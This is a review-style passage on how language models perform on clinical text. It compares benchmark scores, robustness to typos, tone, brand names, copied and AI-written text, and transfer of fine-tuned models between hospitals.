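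*Benchmarking large language models for biomedical natural language processing applications and recommendations* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama-family models on twelve datasets from the biomedical literature, and compared them with the best published results of BERT and BART models fine-tuned on each dataset. *Auditing frontier general-purpose large language models in biomedical tasks* (Hou, Zhan and colleagues at the University of Minnesota, 2026) extended the protocol to GPT-4o and GPT-5. The table reports accuracy for MedQA and F1 for the other tasks.

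| Task | Trained model | GPT-4, zero-shot | GPT-4, five examples | GPT-5, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical names (BC5CDR) | 0.950 | 0.799 | 0.798 | 0.874 |
| Disease names (NCBI Disease) | 0.909 | 0.583 | 0.639 | 0.691 |
| Drug interactions (DDI2013) | 0.792 | 0.297 | 0.328 | 0.786 |
| MedQA | 0.420 | 0.716 | 0.765 | 0.956 |

GPT-4 scored far higher than the trained model on the exam questions but 15 to 50 points lower on zero-shot extraction, and all of these tests used edited text. GPT-5 still trailed by 8 points on chemicals and 22 on diseases. A model can thus score 96 on an exam and 69 on finding disease names when neither test uses clinical notes, so a good part of the gap between 92 and 44 must come from the change of task. How much comes from the notes themselves is unknown. Finding out would require trained models' scores on BRIDGE's own tasks, so that the shortfall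 there could be compared with the shortfall on edited text.

The increase in the drug-interaction score, from 0.328 to 0.786, is too large to accept without question. Prompts or scoring may have changed between the two studies, which report different scores for GPT-4 on the same dataset of simplified research articles, 0.241 in one and 0.486 in the other.

As with extraction, the trained model scored higher than the general models on summarisation. On PubMed articles it reached 0.43 on ROUGE-L, which measures how much word order a summary shares with the reference, while the general models in the Minnesota audit scored about 0.21. Hou and colleagues found that the general models wrote higher-level summaries and left out much of the detailed evidence. Even the best trained system scored below 0.5, so readers can conclude little from a summary score of 35 out of 100.

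Models lose some points because of flaws in the benchmarks. Experts reviewed cases where GPT-5 had disagreed with the reference answer and found outdated medical standards, questions with more than one defensible label, and annotation errors. In several cases they preferred GPT-5's answer.

### MedHELM, where the same models score 70 and more

Models score much higher on another benchmark that includes many real records. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) started from a list of what health workers do. Twenty-nine clinicians checked the list and helped expand it to 121 tasks in 22 groups. The researchers then found or built 37 benchmarks to cover all the groups. Thirteen are new, including 12 built from electronic health records. Fourteen of the 37 datasets are private, which lowers the risk of contamination.

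Of the nine models tested, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini did best, each winning 66% of its comparisons with the other models. Average scores ranged from 0.68 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.77 for o3-mini.

| Category | Range over nine models |
|---|---|
| Patient communication and education | 0.76–0.89 |
| Writing clinical notes | 0.74–0.85 |
| Clinical decision support | 0.63–0.77 |
| Medical research assistance | 0.65–0.75 |
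| Administration and workflow | 0.53–0.63 |

DeepSeek-R1 averages 0.75 on MedHELM and 44 on BRIDGE, probably mainly because of how the answers are scored. For MedHELM's 13 benchmarks with free-text answers, three language models mark each response for accuracy, completeness and clarity, so an answer worded differently from the reference can still get full marks. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.85 for writing clinical notes under this system, while the best model at summarisation on BRIDGE scored 34.7. MedHELM also includes MedQA, MedMCQA and other exam sets, which raise the average.

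The jury of models is an imperfect guide to clinicians' judgement. On 56 responses that clinicians also rated, its agreement with them was 0.47 on the intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement. The clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.43, and BERTScore, an automatic comparison of embeddings, reached 0.44. With so few responses, these small differences may be chance. A score of 0.85 therefore means that other language models rated the note highly, and that doctors would agree with that rating only about as much as they agree with one another.

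Some tasks were hard for models in both benchmarks. In MedHELM, all nine models did poorly at assigning billing codes to MIMIC-IV notes, calculating medical values from patient notes, and turning a question into a database query. They did best at extracting specific information from notes, which seems to contradict BRIDGE's result. The results may differ because many of BRIDGE's extraction tasks require a complete list of phrases, each labelled with the right type.

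MedHELM and BRIDGE differ more in how they rank models. Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked last of nine in MedHELM, but in BRIDGE it ranked third without examples and first with them. The two studies used different versions of it, which may explain some of the difference. A hospital that picked a model from either ranking would still be relying heavily on how the benchmark's designers chose and scored the tasks.

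### Twenty-nine conditions in 380 notes

*Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues, November 2026), a study from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), provides the best evidence on a simple reading task with real English notes. The researchers used 180 admission notes from the NIH's own hospital (median length 1,043 words) and 200 discharge notes from MIMIC-IV (median length 1,553 words). For each note, they asked 46 models a separate yes-or-no question about whether the patient had each of 29 conditions, such as diabetes, depression or renal failure. A separate model extracted the answer from each response, so formatting mattered little. Here are some of the results, in percent.

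| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.6 | 69.7 | 72.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 66.7 | 78.8 | 72.2 |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 69.0 | 75.4 | 72.1 |
| GPT-4 | 60.9 | 83.1 | 70.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 58.4 | 80.9 | 67.9 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 100.0 | 15.1 | 26.3 |

Llama 3.3 missed about a quarter of the recorded conditions, and 30% of those it reported were not in the reference labels. This may be accurate enough for assembling a research cohort if someone checks the results, but it is not accurate enough for filling in a problem list unsupervised.

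An F1 score of 72.5 can't be compared directly with an exam score of 92 because the two are on different scales. Of the 11,020 combinations of note and condition, the reference labels mark 1,666 as present. The published recall and precision imply that Llama 3.3 made about 950 mistakes, an accuracy of 91%. Answering "no" every time would give 85%, so accuracy overstates the model's performance here. The last row of the table shows the opposite case, a model that answered "yes" every time.

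The newer models were not always better. Qwen 2.5 72B had higher precision than Qwen 1.5 72B but missed many more conditions, and its F1 score was four points lower. A hospital that wants to find every patient with a condition might prefer the older model because of its higher recall. It also wouldn't have to send its notes to an outside company, because several open models matched GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The study appeared in late 2026, but its newest models date from around the beginning of 2025, so its results don't show how well current models perform.

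The reference labels may be unreliable. A medical student labelled all the NIH notes and a first-year radiology resident labelled all the MIMIC notes, both under a senior radiologist. Each dataset had only one reader, so there is no way to tell how often two readers would have disagreed. The resident recorded peptic ulcer disease in 23.5% of the MIMIC patients, while the student recorded it in 4.4% of the NIH patients. The MIMIC figure is surprisingly high for randomly chosen hospital patients, and the resident may have used a looser definition than the student. If so, a model that read those notes correctly would have lost points.

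Mukherjee and colleagues normally left out unusable answers, but they also tested counting them as errors, which is close to BRIDGE's rule. This lowered the scores of 42 of the 46 models only slightly, by a median of 0.6 points. The other four, all early Llama and Qwen models, had failed to give a usable answer 31% to 65% of the time, and the F1 score of Qwen 1 14B fell from 58.7 to 5.4. BRIDGE's rule may therefore lower a capable recent model's score only slightly on yes-or-no questions. It could lower scores more on extraction, where the required format is more elaborate.

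### Telling a faulty note from its correct twin

Finding mistakes in notes is a harder test, because the model has to judge whether the text is correct. Zhang and Beheshti reported in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (August 2026) that 13 of 15 models did worse than chance. They used four sets of paired texts in English, Chinese and Japanese. The texts in each pair differ by one sentence, which in one of them contains an error, such as naming the wrong bacterium as the cause of an infection. The model is given one text at a time and classifies it as containing an error or not. The main measure is the share of pairs in which the model classifies both texts correctly, which would be 25% with random guessing.

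The usual scores, such as F1, don't show whether a model can tell a text from its twin. On a balanced dataset, a model that flags every text can't do this, yet it has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and so an F1 score of 0.67. Gemma 3 4B came close to flagging every text. On the English set from the MEDEC benchmark, it was among the top three models by F1 but among the bottom three when scored by pairs.

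"Below chance" still needs care, because the 25% applies only to a coin that says "error" half the time. A random guesser that flags 90% of texts gets both right in only 0.9 · 0.1 = 9% of pairs. The two texts are also nearly identical, so even a fairly good model will often give both the same verdict. It helps to look only at the pairs where the verdicts differ. If *r* is the share of pairs with both verdicts right and *w* the share with both wrong, then

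*r − w = sensitivity + specificity − 1*,

where sensitivity is the share of faulty texts that the model flags and specificity the share of correct texts that it passes. The pairs in which it flags both texts, or neither, cancel out. The last two columns below are calculated in this way from the published averages, and are approximate because some texts have no twin or share one.

| Model | Sensitivity, % | Specificity, % | Both right, % | Both wrong, % | Right when verdicts differ |
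|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 69.4 | 51.4 | 28.0 | 7.2 | 80% |
| UltraMedical 70B | 47.0 | 73.5 | 25.7 | 5.2 | 83% |
| MedGemma 27B | 61.2 | 56.0 | 23.1 | 5.9 | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.6 | 51.4 | 20.0 | 5.0 | 80% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 94.2 | 7.2 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 59% |
| Mistral 7B | 88.8 | 10.9 | 7.1 | 7.4 | 49% |

MedGemma 27B and Llama 3.1 70B are among the 13 models that scored "below chance", but when they gave the two texts different verdicts, they picked the faulty one four times out of five. They have some ability to recognise errors, and mostly fail because they give both texts the same verdict. Mistral 7B, by contrast, seems to be guessing.

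The wording of the prompt strongly affected the verdicts. On one English set, Llama 3.1 70B got between 9% and 45% of pairs right, depending on the prompt and on whether its output was sampled randomly. Zhang and Beheshti also had the models quote their evidence. When a model flagged both texts in a MEDEC pair, it had quoted the faulty sentence from the faulty text about 70% of the time, compared with 13% for a sentence picked at random. They conclude that the models find the right sentence but misjudge it. They also allow that the altered sentence may often be the one that names the diagnosis, which the models would quote anyway.

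These results are not strong evidence about ward notes. This MEDEC set consists of vignettes from medical board examinations with errors added, and the Japanese set comes from Japan's licensing examination. The models answer multiple-choice questions well on similar edited text, so they failed here because the task is difficult. Real notes could make it even harder.

GPT-5 mini, the only commercial model in the study, got both texts right in 42.3% of the MEDEC pairs, compared with 24.3% for the best open model. When it gave the two texts in a pair different verdicts, it was correct about nine times in ten, by the same calculation. Larger and newer models may do better, but Zhang and Beheshti did not test any.

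A hospital has no correct version of each note to compare with, and most of its notes will not contain a serious error. If 5% did, MedGemma 27B would correctly flag 3.1% of all notes and wrongly flag 41.8%, given the sensitivity and specificity in the table. Only about one flag in fifteen would point to a real error.

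## Which features of clinical notes cause errors

Researchers can use controlled edits to find which features of clinical notes cause errors, since a low score alone doesn't show this. So far, they have mostly edited exam questions, abstracts and patients' messages, and only a few experiments have used real hospital records.

### Spelling errors and missing words

Joshi (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, introduced three kinds of error into texts: typing errors, homophones (such as "decease" for "disease") and deleted words. The errors affected 10% of the characters or words at the lowest level and 30% to 50% at the highest. A GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, a small relative of BERT, then classified tweets by sentiment and abstracts by type of disease. The GPT and Llama models also answered questions about synthetic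 clinical notes.

Of 270 scores, 151 improved or fell by less than 5%. These scores come from only 72 tests, since Joshi scored each test in three or four ways, but counting each test once gives a similar result.

| Damage | Tests | Improved, or fell by under 5% | Fell by 5% to 50% | Fell by more than half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 24 | 15 | 9 | 0 |
| Homophones | 24 | 17 | 7 | 0 |
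| Deleted words | 24 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

Few hospital notes have errors in a tenth of their characters, so ordinary typing errors are probably not a main cause of low scores. Deleting words lowered scores more, but the program deleted only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. At the highest deletion level, a ten-word sentence with five such words lost all five, which left too little for any reader to answer from.

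Some of the improvements are artefacts. One abstract about gallbladder cancer had the reference label "digestive system disease", but the model reasonably answered "neoplasm". After the edits damaged the words "carcinoma" and "cancer", it gave the reference answer. On the questions about notes, 15 of the GPT model's 27 scores rose when the text got worse. Those scores measure how closely an answer's wording matches a reference and may be too crude to detect a small loss of content.

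Older models were much more fragile. In *Stress Test Evaluation of Biomedical Word Embeddings* (2021), BERT-family models lost an average of 31% to 43% of their original score, depending on the type of alteration. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 kept nearly the same accuracy in a 2024 test with single misspelt words. Misspelt drug names may be harder, because the rest of the sentence often fits several drugs. In *Detecting Misspelled Drug Names Using Transformer-Based Language Models*, GPT-4o had an F1 score of 0.721, compared with 0.855 for a small specialised model.

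### Tone and layout in patients' messages

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, found that even extra spaces can change a model's advice. They tested GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and the medical model Palmyra-Med on 61 cancer patients' questions, with AI-written summaries of the cases, and on 147 health questions from Reddit. Among other things, they recorded whether the model advised the patient to manage the problem at home. A model can give different advice when given the same message twice, so they subtracted that ordinary variation. They also measured diagnostic accuracy on 1,333 cases, mostly from MedQA.

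| Edit | Change in home-care advice, % | Patients wrongly advised to manage at home, % | Change in diagnostic accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 | −7.0 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 | −8.7 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 | −7.7 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 | −8.0 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 2.3 | not tested |
| Dramatic tone | 12.9 | 5.9 | not tested |

The overall accuracy of the advice did not change, so fewer errors of other kinds must have offset the additional cases of too little care. Diagnostic accuracy fell by 7% to 8% with each of four edits: lower case, capitals, typing errors, and changing the patient's gender where it was medically irrelevant. Such different edits are unlikely to do equal harm for separate reasons, so something common to all the edited versions may be responsible.

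Doctors also react to tone, but apparently less than models do. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) reports that models changed their treatment recommendations more than clinicians did when only the patient's gender or the style of the text changed. In *SDoH-Aware Narrative Anchoring Bias in Medical LLMs for Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support*, Choudhury and Saha (2026) presented 300 exam cases, each in three patient voices. Qwen2.5 7B answered 56% of the versions correctly, but in 32% of the cases it was right on one version and wrong on another. An instruction to ignore writing style made no significant difference. No doctor checked that the three versions were medically equivalent, and the models were small.

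Average accuracy can hide such reversals because they partly cancel out. These results only suggest a possible risk for ward notes, since staff don't write the way worried patients do.

### Missing information and irrelevant detail

Doctors have to find the relevant facts that exam questions supply. Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, tested the effect of this difference using 2,400 real patients from MIMIC-IV, all with abdominal pain from one of four diseases. *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), which reuses the cases, reports 957 with appendicitis, 648 with cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), 538 with pancreatitis and 257 with diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall). Underscores replace the name of the disease throughout the text.

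In one version of the task, the model receives the history, physical examination, laboratory results and imaging reports together. In the other, it starts with the history and must request everything else. The companion article *We Need More Realistic Benchmarks for AI Models in Medicine* reports that the best model, from the Llama 2 family, reached 73% with all the information and 54.9% when it had to gather it. Doctors averaged 89%. The models also tried to use tools that did not exist and ignored the required format, so the 18-point drop is not due only to missing information.

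Hager and colleagues then presented the same results in a different order, which changed accuracy considerably. Giving the models only one type of result often improved accuracy, even though important facts were missing. This suggests that the additional text made the relevant facts harder for the models to use. Long records were especially difficult for Llama 2, which could process only about 4,000 tokens at a time.

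These edits often raised accuracy for one disease and lowered it for others. With only four diseases, an edit that just made a model output "appendicitis" more often would have the same effect. Part of the sensitivity may therefore be a change in how often the model outputs each diagnosis.

The Llama 2 results are out of date. In BRIDGE, DeepSeek-R1 scored 92.6 on a version of this task that supplies the information. Treatment scores are still uneven in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026), which covers the same four diseases. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 99.0% on removing the appendix in appendicitis and 96.8% on removing the gallbladder in cholecystitis, but 57.3% on ERCP, an endoscopic procedure on the bile ducts, in 22 patients with pancreatitis. GPT-OSS-120B scored 53.1% on removing the gallbladder. Overall scores like these don't show whether the order in which models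 receive test results still matters.

### Abbreviations

A model may not recognise an abbreviation, or it may assign the wrong meaning, as could happen with "RA" in the invented progress note. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) compared how often models expand abbreviations correctly with how often the abbreviations occur in training text. The smallest LLaMA model (7 billion parameters) recognised "CR" as "controlled release" 10% of the time, the largest (65 billion) 78%, and one of intermediate size 88%. Larger models generally did better on the abbreviations that were unexpectedly hard for the smallest one.

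A larger model can't make up for missing context in a note. In *Efficient Standardization of Clinical Notes using Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4 rewrote 1,618 notes written by physicians, spelling out abbreviations and correcting errors. A detailed review of 20 notes found no loss of clinical content, but according to the paper, GPT-4 can't resolve an abbreviation whose context is unclear.

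Abbreviations plausibly cause errors in current models, but none of this evidence yet shows how many they cause in diagnosis or extraction. Measuring that would require a controlled edit that spells out the abbreviations in real notes. *ACE-ICD* (2025) used expanded acronyms as additional training text for diagnosis coding, but this changes the model as well as the notes.

### Copied text and long records

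Searle and colleagues estimated in 2021 how much of each note recurs in the next one of the same type. Word overlap gave an average of 43% in MIMIC-III and 49% at King's College Hospital. A measure based on embeddings gave 58% and 65%, but it agreed less well with the researchers' own ratings of 70 pairs of notes, and its higher figures may partly reflect that both notes concern the same patient. Repetition ranged from almost none in some nursing reports to nearly all the text in one type of admission note.

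Repeated text isn't always copied, and it may still be true. The study also missed text copied from one type of note to another. Record systems can log copying directly. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 23,630 inpatient progress notes in which only 18% of the text was typed, while 46% was copied and 36% came from templates.

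Copied text could mislead a model by burying important facts or keeping outdated statements in the record. Cahoon and colleagues mainly tested the first possibility. Their program removes template text and all but the first copy of each repeated passage, which shortened the records of 1,000 Stanford patients by 47%. They then had Gemini 2.5 Pro extract facts from the original and shortened records of two other groups of patients.

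| Patients | Facts extracted | Text removed | Change in F1 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 276 liver transplant recipients | 13 | 24% | +0.004 | −0.005 to +0.013 |
| 100 deliveries | 7 | 31% | −0.009 | −0.023 to +0.004 |

This is direct evidence from real notes that repetition alone hardly affected a capable model from 2025. It doesn't show that outdated text is harmless, because the program keeps the first copy of each passage, so an old drug order stays in the record. Many of the facts were also long-term conditions, which don't go out of date. A question about the patient's current drugs would be a better test of the effect of outdated text.

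Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, added copied or template text to 300 records from MIMIC-III. Even when this text made up half the record, Gemma 4 26B summarised the hospital stay about as well as before, although earlier research had found that models often miss information in the middle of long inputs. The original records had at most about 32,000 tokens, so the result may not hold for a chart that covers many years.

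AI-written summaries of the earlier notes did slightly more harm than copied text of the same length. When they made up a quarter of the record, they lowered the overlap between the seven models' summaries and the doctor's own by 0.7 to 1.1 points. Copied notes that an AI had only reworded had no such effect, so the cause was the content of the AI-written summaries, not their style. The models' summaries became longer and made more claims that were missing from the doctor's summary, but hardly any more that contradicted it. Some of the measured loss may therefore reflect extra detail rather than error.

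Liu and colleagues also inserted an unconfirmed diagnosis, described as "possible", into one existing passage. Gemma 4 26B included it in the summary in 25% of cases when the diagnosis often accompanies the patient's main disease, and in 16% when it rarely does. The summaries always still described it as only "possible". A clinician reviewed 24 of the insertions and found that the record did not support 14 of them. Seven of those 14 reached the summary, and five of the seven would probably have led to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. The problem did not show up in the usual quality scores.

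The models were told to preserve any uncertainty in the notes, so they were arguably summarising a faulty record faithfully. The two models rated most accurate on the original records also repeated the false suspicions most often. Outdated statements could cause errors in the same way, but this experiment did not test them.

### Brand names of drugs

Exam questions nearly always use generic drug names, while doctors often write brand names. In a Canadian family practice, 45% of 9,763 charts used only brand names for a selected group of drugs and 32% used only generic names, according to *Examining patterns in medication documentation of trade and generic names*. Over 99% of the charts with metformin used the generic name, but only 7% of those with sildenafil (Viagra) did.

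In *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) replaced generic drug names with brand names in 378 MedQA and 348 MedMCQA questions. Physicians checked that the questions still made sense. Accuracy fell by 4% on average. Llama 3 70B's accuracy fell from 76.6% to 69.7%, while that of commercial models fell less.

The larger models matched brand and generic names with over 97% accuracy when asked directly, so not knowing the names can't explain the loss. Gallifant and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised test questions. They found word sequences from 99% of the MedQA test questions in a public collection of training text, but from only 34% of the MedMCQA questions. Yet the loss was larger on MedMCQA. Perhaps a model can still recognise a well-memorised question after one name has changed. If so, the loss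 on new text would be larger than on MedQA. The loss on MedMCQA may also be larger because its questions are very short and offer fewer other clues.

Another explanation is that generic names contain hints. The ending "-olol" identifies metoprolol as a beta blocker, but its brand name, Lopressor, has no such ending. In *What's in a Name?* (2026), models tended to assign invented drugs to a class by their endings, and some treated "tablecillin" as a plausible drug. Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026) reports that the open model Olmo 3 showed little specific knowledge of 51% to 59% of the drugs tested, and seemed to rely on parts of the name for another 12% to 18%. Replacing a generic name with a brand name would remove these hints. Neither study tested the effect in clinical notes.

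### Several features at once

The experiments on real hospital records tested copied and AI-written text, inserted diagnoses, and the order and selection of results. The evidence on spelling and brand names comes from other kinds of text. The harm from abbreviations and outdated statements is still mostly assumed.

Artificial typing errors may also be unlike the dangerous mistakes in real notes. A random change usually produces a non-word, such as "diabtes", which a model can recognise and correct. The dangerous mistakes produce another valid statement, such as "hypotension" for "hypertension" or 50 mg for 15 mg, so a model can't detect them from the spelling.

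A combination of features can also cause errors that none of them would cause alone. In the invented progress note, a pasted line continues furosemide, and a later line stops it under its brand name, Lasix. A model that failed to connect the two names would give the following answers when asked whether the man is on furosemide.

| | Later line says "Hold furosemide" | Later line says "Hold Lasix" |
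|---|---|---|
| No pasted order | Right | Right |
| Pasted order present | Right | Wrong |

The error occurs only when both features are present. Adding one at a time to the clean version would therefore make both look harmless, while removing one at a time from the real note would make each look responsible for the whole error. Most of the studies on spelling, tone and drug names added a feature to fairly clean text, so they may underestimate how much that feature matters in a note that already has several others.

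## Transfer between hospitals, and what medical training adds

Even a score on real notes reflects the templates, abbreviations and patients of the hospitals that supplied them. *Generalizable clinical note section identification with large language models* reports that programs for finding the sections of a note, such as the social history, reach F1 scores of up to 0.90 at the hospital that supplied their training notes, but sometimes only 0.6 at another. The best evidence on such losses comes from *outside tests*, which score a model on data from an institution that supplied none of its training data.

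### From New York to Boston

A model may score low at a new hospital because it transfers badly or because the task is harder there. To find out which, researchers can train a second copy of the model on the new hospital's own notes and score both copies there.

In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested transfer between hospitals with Lang1, a family of models they built at the NYU Langone hospital system. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter version on labelled NYU discharge notes to predict whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days. The model had an AUC of 0.77 at NYU (0.5 is guessing) and 0.66 on MIMIC-III, a dataset of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. A copy fine-tuned on MIMIC-III reached only 0.68 there, so most of the drop would have remained after local fine-tuning, perhaps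 because readmission is harder to predict for intensive-care patients.

Fine-tuning on local notes didn't always give better results. Llama 3.2 1B, a general model, scored 0.61 on MIMIC-III after fine-tuning on NYU's notes and 0.58 after fine-tuning on MIMIC-III's own. NYU had more labelled notes, and the advantage disappeared when the researchers cut both sets to the same size.

### Local fine-tuning in Pakistan

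The losses were much larger in Hasheminasab, Jamil and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing*, which tested local fine-tuning in both directions. Six clinicians labelled 200 notes from a Pakistani cancer hospital network, and the study used 120 for training and 60 for testing. The researchers fine-tuned four small medical models to mark every problem, test and treatment, using either these training notes or an American dataset with the same three labels. The table gives the F1 scores.

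| Model | US to US | US to Pakistan | Pakistan to Pakistan | Pakistan to US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GatorTron | 0.838 | 0.580 | 0.782 | 0.423 |
| BioMegatron | 0.866 | 0.711 | 0.833 | 0.578 |
| ClinicalBERT | 0.870 | 0.686 | 0.814 | 0.622 |
| BioBERT | 0.867 | 0.697 | 0.832 | 0.593 |

Fine-tuning on 120 local notes took little more than an hour on one graphics processor and raised the local scores by 12 to 20 points, but the tuned models lost 19 to 36 points on the American notes. Local fine-tuning therefore fitted the models to one set of notes without making them better at reading notes in general.

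The models probably learned some of the American annotators' labelling policy. If the Pakistani clinicians marked "severe chest pain" where the American annotators would have marked "chest pain", a model trained on the American labels would lose points even if it understood the note. The study can't separate this effect from the effects of differences in language and patients.

Without fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 scored 0.767 on the American notes and 0.910 on the Pakistani ones, apparently better than any of the locally tuned models. But its published recall equals its accuracy in every extraction test, which is not true of the other models. The two are equal when recall is averaged over all labels, weighted by their frequency, so the researchers probably calculated GPT-3.5's scores differently. If so, its 0.910 is not comparable with BioMegatron's 0.833.

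### Errors that an average conceals

A small drop in average performance can still mean many more errors. In *Improving drug identification in overdose death surveillance*, Funnell, Petousis and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on American death records from 2020 to identify which of nine drug categories had contributed to a death. They then tested the models on 3,335 records from 2023 and 2024.

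| Model | Macro-F1, 2020 records | Macro-F1, later records |
|---|---|---|
| BioClinicalBERT | 0.998 | 0.966 |
| BERT | 0.992 | 0.723 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 0.984 | 0.968 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.994 | 0.959 |

BioClinicalBERT, a version of BERT trained further on MIMIC-III notes, lost only three points. Yet it misclassified 116 of the later records (3.5%), compared with 11 of 7,054 (0.16%) in the original test set. Most of the new errors were in the category "others", where the model often missed unfamiliar drug names.

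Plain BERT's macro-F1 may have fallen to 0.723 because it did badly on only some drugs. A model that scored 0.93 on seven of the nine categories and zero on the other two would also get 0.72. The test does not isolate transfer between places, since Cook County and Los Angeles County supplied records to both sets and the sets are three years apart. The texts are also much simpler than hospital notes, with a median length of seven words.

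Rare but serious findings need separate scores. Thakkar, Silverman and colleagues (2026), in *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients*, fine-tuned three Llama models to detect 13 symptoms, mostly on notes about Covid patients. They tested the models on 23 patients with an implanted nerve stimulator, a treatment for epilepsy and depression, and on six surgical patients. Overall transfer was good. For seizures, the largest model's F1 score was 0.98 on the first group and 0.91 on the second. But while it detected every case of suicidal ideation in the first group, it missed one in five in the second (sensitivity 1.00 and 0.80). Such misses barely change the overall F1 score, which weights each answer by its frequency, because most notes don't mention suicidal thoughts.

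The sensitivity of 0.80 is very uncertain. The three models' sensitivities on the surgical notes were 0.80, 0.70 and 0.50, which could come from as few as ten positive notes. If the best model found eight of ten, the 95% interval would run from about 0.49 to 0.94. The paper states that all three models were less sensitive on the surgical notes, but it reports a higher sensitivity for the smallest model on those notes (0.50) than on the stimulator notes (0.30). Both groups also supplied some of the training notes, so this was not a true external test.

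### Four hospitals and a later half-year

A model can also lose accuracy at the hospital where it was trained, as patients and notes change. Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization in Healthcare AI*, fine-tuned a BERT model on admission notes from four New York hospitals to predict readmission. Its AUC was 0.769 on notes from the training period and 0.736 on notes from new patients in the following six months. Results for these later patients varied widely between the hospitals.

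| Hospital | Training notes | AUC, trained on all four | AUC, trained on that hospital alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102,275 | 0.746 | 0.740 |
| 2 | 51,545 | 0.730 | 0.732 |
| 3 | 4,502 | 0.699 | 0.716 |
| 4 | 3,451 | 0.512 | 0.572 |

Rahman and colleagues attribute the poor result at Hospital 4 partly to its small number of training notes. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same model had an AUC of 0.709 there on notes from the training period. Something at Hospital 4 seems to have changed. If the hospital supplied the same share of the later notes as of the training notes, it had only about 440 later notes, with about 60 readmissions, which gives the AUC a margin of error of about ±0.08. The fall of 0.20 is too large to be chance, but the gain of 0.06 from local fine-tuning could be.

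Local fine-tuning more clearly improved calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and actual frequencies. The average gap between the two fell from 0.42 to 0.22 at Hospital 4 and from 0.27 to 0.08 at Hospital 3.

Perplexity did not reveal the problem. The later notes had a median perplexity of 3.01 at Hospital 4, the same as at Hospital 2, where the model did well. A test on notes from the training period would also have been misleading. Adding similar notes from the other hospitals to the training data raised the AUC at Hospital 4 from 0.709 to 0.748 on notes from the training period, but lowered it from 0.512 to 0.500 on the later notes.

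### Training on papers, notes and exam questions

Developers call models "medical" after different kinds of training. BioBERT is BERT trained further on PubMed abstracts and full papers, and ClinicalBERT was trained further on MIMIC-III notes. This further training only teaches the models to predict words, and they still need labelled examples for each task. Newer medical models usually start from a large general model, which developers often tune on medical questions and answers, including exam questions. Some models combine several of these steps.

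Training on notes helps most if the notes resemble the target. Training on MIMIC-III notes brought small gains on BLUE's four clinical datasets, which fits this, since two of them also came from MIMIC-III. ClinicalBERT had no such advantage in Pakistan, where it scored 0.686 after fine-tuning on American notes, while BioBERT, which was trained on papers, scored 0.697. The likely reason, given by Gabriel (2025) in *Reply to Wang*, is that clinicians' writing styles differ between health systems.

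### Medical models against their general counterparts

In *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem Not to Be Superior to Generalist Models*, Dorfner, Dada and colleagues (2024) expected medical models to beat general ones on tasks that neither was likely to have seen in training. They used case challenges from JAMA and the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), and several tasks based on clinical text. Each cell below gives the general model's accuracy, then the medical version's, in percent.

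| General and medical model | JAMA cases | NEJM cases | Inference from notes | Recognising that information is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, OpenBioLLM 8B | 57.1, 17.9 | 64.3, 30.0 | 74.1, 44.9 | 56.3, 1.6 |
| Llama 3 70B, OpenBioLLM 70B | 65.0, 66.4 | 74.6, 74.1 | 79.4, 80.9 | 91.7, 62.9 |
| Mistral 7B, BioMistral 7B | 52.1, 27.9 | 46.4, 37.2 | 69.9, 62.8 | 42.5, 7.8 |
| Mistral 7B, JSL-MedMNX 7B | 52.1, 53.6 | 46.4, 46.7 | 69.9, 79.3 | 42.5, 52.3 |
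| Llama 2 70B, Med42 70B | 45.7, 52.9 | 43.5, 56.5 | 61.7, 75.4 | not tested |

Medical training clearly helped Med42 and had mixed effects on JSL-MedMNX, which did better on inference but worse on most other tasks with long records. OpenBioLLM 70B matched Llama 3 70B, its general counterpart, on the journal cases but did worse on clinical work. Its F1 score for assigning exact diagnosis codes to discharge summaries was 7.4, against 19.7 for Llama 3 70B. It was also much worse at recognising when a record doesn't contain the answer. A model with this weakness might invent a name for the unnamed antibiotic in the progress note described earlier.

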